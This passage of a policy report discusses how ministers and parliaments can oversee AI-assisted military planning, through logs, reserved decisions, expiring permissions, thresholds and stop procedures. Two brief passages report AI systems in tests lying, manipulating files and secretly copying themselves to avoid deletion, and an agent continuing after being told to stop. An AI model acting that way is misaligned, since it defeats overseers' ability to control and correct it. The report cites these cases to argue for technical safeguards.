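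### What outside overseers can see

Several bodies could investigate part of an AI-assisted plan. Their powers differ a great deal.

| Overseer | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Defence Committee | The ministry's policy, spending and administration | Ministers decide which secret papers it sees |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | The three intelligence agencies and, by agreement, Defence Intelligence | It normally cannot examine current operations, and ministers can withhold material |
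| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Surveillance and other intrusive powers, with access to records and systems | The remit does not cover military plans |
| US armed services committees | Defence policy, budgets and operations, including in secret sessions | In practice they rely on the Pentagon to hand over plans |
| US intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, on which the law entitles them to full and current information | Ordinary military operations fall mostly outside their remit |
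| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all of the department's records | The Secretary can block an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans |
| GAO, Congress's audit agency | Spending, programmes and management | It has weaker access to intelligence and cannot order changes |
| The Dutch intelligence review committee, CTIVD | The civilian and military intelligence services, with direct access to their systems | It does not review campaign plans |
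| Canada's review agency, NSIRA | National security and intelligence work in any department | It cannot see cabinet secrets |

The bodies with the deepest access tend to cover a narrow subject, and those that cover a broad subject depend on what the ministry gives them. Errors in the same plan can therefore fall under different overseers. In the sea deployment, a false ship count might come from Defence Intelligence, which the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees, while the faulty scoring rule belongs to a joint headquarters, which the Defence Committee oversees. Neither committee would easily see how the two errors combined.

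By law, the US Secretary of Defense may stop the Pentagon's inspector general from carrying out an audit or investigation on certain subjects, including "sensitive operational plans". The inspector general must report any such block to Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary must then explain it. This reporting requirement is a weaker safeguard if the inspector general fears dismissal, and President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general and many others in January 2025.

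Canada's committee of parliamentarians on national security has no right to information about current defence intelligence work that supports military operations, including the plans. The country's expert agency, NSIRA, has no equivalent restriction. Other countries that do not trust politicians with live plans could copy this arrangement, but their elected members would have to rely on the experts' summary.

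Parliament can learn about a department's use of AI through an ordinary hearing. In Australia, Chris Crozier, the defence department's AI chief, told a joint select committee that he had interviewed more than 60 people applying AI in the department and now had a "comprehensive portfolio" of the work, iTnews reported. Members could ask to see that list in private to find out whether any entry ranks options for ministers. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has also reported on AI in the intelligence agencies, and found that many had set up boards to govern it. Sarah Logan of the Australian National University, in one of the briefs in Erskine's collection, wants such discussions to cover the tools' accuracy as well as the ethics of using them.

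### The Lords' call for oversight

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee wanted Parliament to be at the centre of decisions on developing and using autonomous weapons, with enough information and debating time to question ministers in advance. It accepted that some material had to stay secret but rejected secrecy as a way to avoid accountability.

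According to Computer Weekly's summary, the government replied in February 2024 that its approach was already cautious throughout. It also rejected the committee's request to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. Without an agreed definition, Parliament will struggle to tell which systems a minister's assurance covers.

The ministry published JSP 936 in November 2024, which gave Parliament something specific to ask about. The Commons Defence Committee's January 2025 report on AI in defence dealt mainly with skills, suppliers and the slow pace of adoption. The Lords' recommendations concerned weapons, so the government could have accepted all of them without covering planning software.

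### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The act's main reasons for this exemption are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

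The exemption depends more on how a system is used than on how it was designed. If a headquarters uses a commercial language model to draft war plans, that use is exempt, although the company that sells the model still has duties for the civilian version. If the ministry later lends its planning tool to a civilian agency for flood relief, the act can apply to that use.

The result looks odd beside the Dutch scandal. A system that assesses claims for public benefits can count as high-risk, and the act's rules for such systems include human oversight and automatic logs kept for at least six months. The act sets no such requirements for a system that ranks options for sending an army abroad. National parliaments can still impose them, and a defence ministry could adopt them voluntarily, though it would need to keep its logs for much longer than six months.

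### The record an inquiry would need

Deeks recommends that defence ministries commit to open and thorough reviews of AI errors, modelled on reviews of civilian casualties. Computer Weekly reports that American forces hit a girls' school during the war with Iran, killing at least 165 people, most of them children. The site had been part of a naval compound until 2016, and Amnesty International and The New York Times suggested that the forces had relied on outdated information. Nobody has confirmed whether AI selected the school. A review would have to establish whether the mistake came from software or an old map, and whether a person checked either, which outsiders cannot do without the records.

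For a plan that reached a minister, such as the sea deployment, an inquiry would need at least these records:

| Record | What an inquiry could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The minister's guidance, with the aims and scoring rule that staff entered | Whether speed replaced the aim of reassuring the ally without alarming its neighbour |
| The model's version, settings and standing instructions | Whether an update moved the second harbour down the ranking |
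| The documents and data supplied, with their sources and dates | Where the assumption that the port would open in two days came from |
| Every option and score, including repeated runs | Whether the system had found a better plan that staff left out |
| Staff edits, checks and written disagreements | Who chose the three options, and who objected |
| The paper or screen the minister saw, and the time | Whether the assumption was visible while refusal was still practical |
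| The minister's questions, decision and reasons | Why the minister accepted the risk |
| Later changes, and who or what approved them | Whether the convoy followed the plan that the minister had authorised |

Müller and colleagues want integrators to log a language model's inputs and outputs thoroughly, partly because commercial models come with almost no documentation of how they work. They also warn that powerful users may secretly use the public version instead of a restrictive official system. An adviser who pasted the three options into a chatbot on a private phone would leave no record in the ministry's logs.

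The Pentagon inspector general's investigation of Pete Hegseth's Signal messages about the Yemen strikes is a close precedent. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The app had deleted many of the messages, and investigators could reconstruct the conversation largely because a journalist who had been added to the group by mistake had published his copy.

Complete logs can also mislead an inquiry. Erskine and Jenny Davis warn in their joint brief that organisations can cite a system's output as the deciding factor because it is well documented, even when nobody can fully explain it. A 90-page log could then distract an inquiry from a two-minute conversation in which an official told the minister that refusal was impossible.

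The records have to last for many years. The Chilcot inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion of Iraq, and over a similar period a supplier would probably retire the model used for a plan. If the ministry has no copy of the model, the saved inputs and outputs will be the only evidence left. Text takes up little space, so the cost of storage hardly justifies deleting it.

A more serious concern is that officials who expect parliament to read every draft may stop writing down their doubts and raise them only in conversation. A ministry could reduce this risk by sealing the most sensitive records and opening them only to a cleared committee or a formal inquiry. Someone other than the planners should control the sealed copy, because the planners might be tempted to alter it after a failure.

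*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence studies centre, distinguishes traceability from accountability. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, using logs and the origins of its data. Accountability also requires a person to defend the judgement. Engineers cannot recover the minister's reasons later, so the minister should write them down before the operation begins. For example, if a minister approved a naval plan that relied on a single port to reach an ally quickly, two sentences on why the speed justified that reliance would give parliament something to dispute.

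## Which decisions should ministers reserve, and how can the limits be enforced?

Ministers can write down reasons only for the decisions that reach them. A ministry therefore needs a list of reserved decisions that only the minister, or a named higher authority, may take, although officials and AI systems may prepare them. The list should be short, because a minister who has to approve every decision won't read any of them closely. The best candidates are decisions that are hard to reverse or that change an operation's political purpose.

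### Five candidates

The decision to start a war is the most obvious one for ministers to reserve. The sociologist Jenny Davis, in a brief in Erskine's collection, wants governments to ban automating it outright. She would keep senior officers and intelligence specialists at the centre of the decision, because people with mainly technical training are poorly placed to judge an attack's consequences.

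Widening a war is easier to miss because it can begin with an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) discusses an imagined meeting of Estonian and Russian border patrols, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and fires his rifle by mistake, and the Russian robot records the gunshots. A sergeant who had seen the man fall might hold fire. In the sea deployment, a routine change of route could bring warships close enough to the neighbour's coast to cause a similar misunderstanding.

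American law reserves part of the decision to go to war for Congress, but the reservation is weak. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities, and the think tank Defense Priorities notes that consulting means more than informing lawmakers afterwards. Ravert (2026) argues that existing legal frameworks were not designed for drone and missile strikes supported by cyber operations. After the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against making the president seek approval for further attacks, according to Ruhl's *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (2026). War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* points out that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements against an executive that disobeys them. It has to use its control of money, its oversight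 powers or impeachment. A minister's list of reserved decisions would be just as weak if nobody could detect a breach or act on it.

The third decision ministers could reserve is changing the political aim. This has to include changes to the scoring rule, since a programme engineer could otherwise alter the aim without realising it. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* describes the same difficulty in American law, where Congress has authorised "necessary and appropriate force" so broadly that programmers would struggle to build an algorithm that captured what Congress and the president intended.

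The fourth is mobilisation, such as calling up reservists or taking over civilian ships. It is expensive, and neighbours can see it. A planning system might recommend calling up 5,000 reservists because it correctly predicts that they would speed up loading. But a neighbour may take the call-up as preparation for an attack. In 1914 the German plan put the assault on Liège within days of mobilisation, so ordering mobilisation was almost the same as ordering the assault.

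In most nuclear powers, the head of state or government already decides on nuclear use, and the defence minister only advises. The last decision ministers might reserve is whether to let a system run a plan, which determines who will take later decisions. Without a rule, a headquarters might grant that permission by changing a software setting.

### What the nuclear commitments bind

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

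This is the clearest precedent for keeping a military decision away from AI, because two rivals agreed on it. But it is only one sentence in an account of a meeting, with no provision for inspectors or penalties. It also does not define control or specify which human must have it, so a president who took two minutes to approve a strike recommended by software could claim to have complied.

The American law is more specific. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the working of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from the proper authority, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section creates no penalty or duty to report. It protects the execution of the president's decision more clearly than the advice behind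 it, and it supports using AI to make planning more efficient. A Secretary of Defense could cite it to keep software out of the launch procedure, but it would help much less against software that wrote the attack options. The history of the American nuclear war plan suggests that a president's real choices depend on how planners write those options.

Benjamin Zala, in another brief that Erskine collected, therefore wants risk assessments to cover early-warning intelligence as well as launch orders, and limits on what officials use AI-assisted warnings for. A complete ban on AI near nuclear decisions might go too far, since Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders recognise when an adversary is acting out of fear. They rely on thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban missile crisis, so this benefit is still hypothetical.

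### Deeks on delegating the start of a war

A decision can be under human control without being under civilian control. President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the armed forces launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. Ashley Deeks gives both examples in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, and worries that such delegations can weaken civilian command, produce actions the president did not intend, and hide who made a decision. Allowing an autonomous system to respond to an attack may be the same kind of delegation, made to a machine instead of an officer.

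Her longer article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, adds that control of war passes from civilians to the military when presidents delegate decisions to people below the Secretary of Defense. It finds that Congress, and sometimes the president, does not know about every delegation in force. According to *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, Donald Trump passed more power to lower-level officials and officers in his first term. A ministry that let software act on its own could easily lose track of what it had delegated in the same way. It would help to keep a register of each task that software may carry out without new approval and the person who allowed it.

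Eisenhower put his nuclear instructions in writing. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* quotes his request to Thomas Gates, a senior Pentagon civilian, to brief the commanders so that all were "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit of these instructions". Officials cannot brief software on the spirit of an order, so they can only write down as much of the intention as possible, then test whether the software's outputs fit it.

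Deeks wants Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight, and every state to check whether its own law lets a leader delegate the use of force at all. In her brief for the Australian government, she says that senior leaders should give clear instructions about when such delegation is proper, and that contracts should give the ministry good information about a system's data, training and limits. She also advises states to hesitate to use systems that are no more accurate than people, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

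Her accuracy test suits some tasks much better than others. A ministry can measure how often software mistakes a flock of birds for a missile but, for the reasons Müller and colleagues gave, not how often it is right when it warns that a neighbour is about to attack. The test therefore gives a minister no basis for delegating decisions that depend on such warnings. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of one of her lectures, Deeks calls the wider problem a "double black box" because official secrecy surrounds systems that are themselves hard to understand.

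Advocates of fewer limits reply that rivals will not wait. In his January 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues on moral grounds that leaders may also fail in their responsibilities if they refuse AI that could reasonably protect civilians or their own forces.

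The argument that there is no time to consult a minister is convincing when a decision has to be made within seconds. A ship's crew cannot call the minister about an incoming missile, so the minister has to approve the defensive system beforehand and limit what it may shoot at. The argument is much weaker for a reinforcement that takes ten days, because a two-hour wait for the minister takes less than 1 per cent of that time. Rival states could also agree on limits. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states could bring decision support into the existing talks on autonomous weapons or start separate talks. Their proposal concerns targeting, and talks on planning software would be even harder because nobody can inspect a rival's staff work.

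### Turning a written limit into a working one

A minister should begin with a page that states the aim and the prohibited outcomes. Some of these are easy to write into software. For example, a program can check every proposed route against a rule that no warship may come within 20 nautical miles of the neighbour's coast, but a person has to judge whether a route satisfies "do not alarm the neighbour". Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher, took a similar view at a 2023 conference session, saying that software may calculate safety and mission effectiveness but should leave the trade-off between them to people (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*).

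The limits also need technical controls. According to CNAS, AI systems in test settings have lied, deleted and manipulated files, and tried to make secret copies of themselves to avoid deletion. These tests do not show how often a planning system would overstep its limits in a headquarters, but they are a reason not to rely on written instructions alone. If a planning system may move only cargo ships, its account should have no access to the system that sends orders to warships, so that the model cannot send those orders even if it ignores its instructions.

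Cyber weapons offer a rough comparison. CNAS contrasts Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges and had spread far beyond them by 2010, with NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. Stuxnet infected computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards prevented it from damaging them. NotPetya had none and caused $10bn of damage. Both were much simpler than a language model, but Stuxnet's safeguards kept working after its makers lost control of where it spread, which no written instruction to its operators could have achieved.

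Permission to run a plan should expire. The minister could grant it for 72 hours at a time. American law offers a partial precedent, requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon, and to say how long it expects the waiver to last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law does not require another notice if the waiver runs longer, and they want Congress to add one. The ministry must also decide what happens when permission expires, since a convoy cannot stop in mid-ocean. The safest default is probably for the software to lose its power to issue tasks while the ships continue on the last plan that a person approved.

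Other decisions should return to the minister when a plan crosses a threshold, and officials have to allow for the time this takes. If briefing the minister and getting an answer takes two hours, a warship travelling at 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in that time. To protect the 20-mile limit, the software has to raise the alarm at 50 miles. Thresholds should also apply to the total change from the plan the minister approved, not the change from the latest version. Otherwise a system that is allowed to delay a ship by six hours without asking could do so four times and delay it by a day.

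The main objection to thresholds is that they could overwhelm the minister. If the software makes 150 changes a day and one in 100 crosses a threshold, the minister gets one or two calls a day. If one in ten does, the minister gets 15 calls, which take five hours at 20 minutes each, and by the third day will probably approve whatever the duty officer suggests. Officials can estimate the number of calls by applying the thresholds to a past exercise before the force sails. They should also send some changes to a named official instead of the minister. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, in their brief for Erskine's project, want experts to identify in advance the points in a system's life that call for a new risk assessment. Most of those, such as a new version of the model, need an engineer's review before they go to a minister.

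Finally, the ministry needs a reliable way to stop the software and a plan that staff can complete without it. Stopping the software should mean cutting its access, because an agent may keep running after a typed request to stop, as the Meta researcher found with her inbox. Staff also need a list of the tasks already sent, because switching off the software does not cancel those tasks or recall a ship that has already sailed.

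A ministry should test both in an exercise. Neil Renic, another contributor to the project, suggests using virtual reality to speed up a simulated crisis until people can no longer intervene properly, so that planners learn where that point lies. He also argues for keeping some "slack", meaning spare time and capacity that looks inefficient until something unexpected happens. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that staff who keep deferring to software may lose the skill to do the work themselves, which is another reason to practise. A headquarters could keep that skill by writing one plan in five without the software, though those plans would take longer.

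### Better advice and the risk of meddling

Limits on software do little to help a minister who is choosing between bad options. The paper given to the minister should disclose which assumptions, forecasts and rankings came from AI, because a general label on the cover does not show where to be careful. At a session Woodcock reported on, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales said that developers are trying to make software flag when it may have become unreliable. Van Diggelen suggested that software should show the advantages and disadvantages of several actions instead of only the one with the highest score. He thought this would make users more critical.

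At least one option should come from people who have not seen the software's output. This takes staff away from other work, and their plan may be worse than one made with the software, so it makes sense only for plans that involve a reserved decision. Any planner, lawyer or analyst who disagrees with the recommendation should be able to add a signed objection that nobody else may edit. Its length should be limited, because a minister will read half a page of dissent but may not read ten pages.

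The minister also needs a technical adviser who can read the logs, question the supplier and speak to the minister without going through the planners. McNamara's analysts had this kind of position, though they worked more on budgets and forces than on live plans. Expert briefings from the officials who run the system cannot replace such an adviser, because those officials have reasons to defend the system.

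Officers may object that all this invites political meddling. A minister who controls the scoring rule could adjust it until their preferred plan came first, then tell parliament that the software had recommended it. An adviser who owes their job to the minister might help. Governments do sometimes overstate how well the evidence supports their policy, as in the published dossier on Iraq's weapons.

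One remedy is to divide control of the inputs between the minister and the analysts. The minister may set how much escalation matters compared with speed, because that is a political judgement, but may not change the analysts' estimate of the chance of escalation. The log should record who set each number and when. A minister could still choose absurd weights, but there would be a record of the choice. The adviser should likewise be allowed to question the planners' work but not to alter it.

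### The IAPS recommendations

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published the memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways. It makes four recommendations to the Pentagon:

1. **Accountability.** Extend the directive on autonomous weapons to decision support. Name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. Make operators review every AI-generated target at each stage, keep readable records of the system's reasoning, and require legal reviews.
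2. **Research.** Pay for more testing, for protection against tampering, and for trials on realistic simulated ranges that include time pressure and a risk of escalation.
3. **Purchasing.** Buy only systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow the intent of commanders and operators.
4. **Training.** Teach operators, commanders and technical staff how the systems fail.

The last three would support almost everything a minister might want, since a threshold is only as reliable as the software that detects when it has been crossed. The first is less suitable for planning. One officer can answer for one engagement in a strike, but a campaign plan has hundreds of authors, and a named colonel could be blamed for an aim that the minister never made clear. Requiring people to review every output at every stage would also defeat the purpose of letting software reschedule cargo. Above all,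 the memo places accountability in the military chain of command and gives the minister no decision to take. Deeks's work fills this gap better because she asks who had the authority to delegate.

American politicians have taken up part of the first recommendation. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The House of Representatives' draft defence bill for 2027 would go further by requiring procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end any use of force involving AI-enabled systems. The Senate's draft is more detailed, but Senate Democrats blocked it in July in protest at the war with Iran. In mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called the legislation's fate uncertain. Even the House text names commanders and operators,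 and it might not cover a planning tool that only drafts options.

Most of the measures for ministers have some precedent, but usually in a different setting.

| Measure | What governments have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits on delegated force | Eisenhower's nuclear instructions | A minister's page of aims and prohibited outcomes for planning software |
| Limits inside the software | Safeguards in the Stuxnet cyber weapon | Separate access rights for each task in a campaign plan |
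| Approvals that expire | Stated durations for American weapons waivers | Permission to run a plan that lapses automatically |
| Thresholds | Decisions that American plan reviews identify in advance for the Secretary | Automatic return of a decision when software crosses a line |
| A stop | Withdrawal of the Patriot system in 2003 | Regular drills that include the minister |
| Disclosure of AI use | Britain's compulsory label | Marking each assumption that came from AI |
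| An independent option | Kaysen's rival nuclear analysis of 1961 | A requirement for one in every major AI-assisted plan |
| Recorded dissent | The American intelligence estimate on Iraq | Signed objections attached to the minister's paper |
| A technical adviser | McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis | An adviser with access to the model's logs |

The precedents in the middle column suggest that the measures are practical, but none involved a language model that wrote a plan for a minister. Nobody has tested whether the measures improve a minister's decisions about AI-assisted plans.

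### Reinforcing an ally, step by step

Suppose an ally asks for help on a Monday and the first ships can sail on Friday evening. The ministry has a system that can draft the plan and then run it. The measures above would divide the work as follows.

| Stage | What reaches the minister | What the system may change alone | What it must refer or stop for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: guidance | A one-page draft of the aim, weights and prohibited outcomes | Nothing | Any change to the weights |
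| Wednesday: options | Three courses of action, one written without AI, with key assumptions and dissent | Its own drafts and simulations | A course that breaks a limit |
| Friday: permission | Two separate requests, one to approve the plan and one to let the system run its cargo movements for 72 hours | Nothing until the minister signs the second | A new version of the model |
| At sea | Half a page each evening on changes and total delay | Berths, trains, unloading order, and delays of up to 18 hours in total | A longer delay, or an escort within 50 miles of the neighbour's coast |
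| A key assumption fails | An immediate call | Nothing | The system loses its power to issue tasks |

On Monday the minister writes that the force should reassure the ally without alarming its neighbour, and gives a low risk of escalation twice the weight of speed. In the United States, lawyers would also have to advise whether the president could act without Congress. King's College London's *AUKUS and War Powers Report* notes that experts still dispute whether a mutual-defence treaty gives a president independent authority to use force, a legal question that no planning system can settle.

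By Wednesday the system has ranked the deep-water port first. A separate team has written a slower plan that uses the smaller harbour up the coast. According to the paper's front page, the deep-water plan depends on the host government opening the port within two days, an estimate that came from software. A naval planner has added half a page arguing that the estimate is too optimistic. The minister chooses the deep-water port but sends engineers to the smaller harbour as a precaution, which is possible only because two days remain before the ships sail.

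On Saturday a railway bridge closes. The system rebooks 14 trains and delays two ships by six hours each. The minister reads about the changes that evening and does not intervene, which is how most of the deployment should run.

On Sunday a storm blocks the escorts' route, and the quickest way round would take them within 40 miles of the neighbour's coast. The system can propose this route but cannot order it. The duty officer calls the minister, and the escorts slow down while they wait. Ninety minutes later the minister refuses, and the convoy takes the longer route and arrives half a day late. The minister had reserved that risk and would have had to explain it if the neighbour had noticed the escorts, though an officer might fairly complain that the neighbour never would have.

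On Monday morning the host government says that the port will stay closed for a week. An official learns this by telephone, because the ministry has assigned someone to check the assumption every day instead of relying on the software to detect a change. This change stops the system. It could probably redirect every ship to the smaller harbour within a minute, and the new schedule might be excellent. But the minister approved a quick arrival through a large port, and the choice is now between three different policies: a slow and very visible build-up nearer the neighbour, a wait at sea, or a return home.

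Staff cut the software's access, and the ships head for a holding area that the planners chose before departure. The system may still draft options, but people issue the orders. After a call to the ally, the minister picks the tested alternative that the separate team wrote on Wednesday. If the neighbour then calls up its reserves and the armed forces want to respond in kind, the decision goes to the head of government, because mobilisation is on the reserved list.

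The arrangement works only if the minister or a deputy can be reached. If nobody can reach the minister within two hours, the decision should pass to a deputy the minister named before the convoy sailed. Without a named deputy, it would fall by default to whichever officer was on duty.
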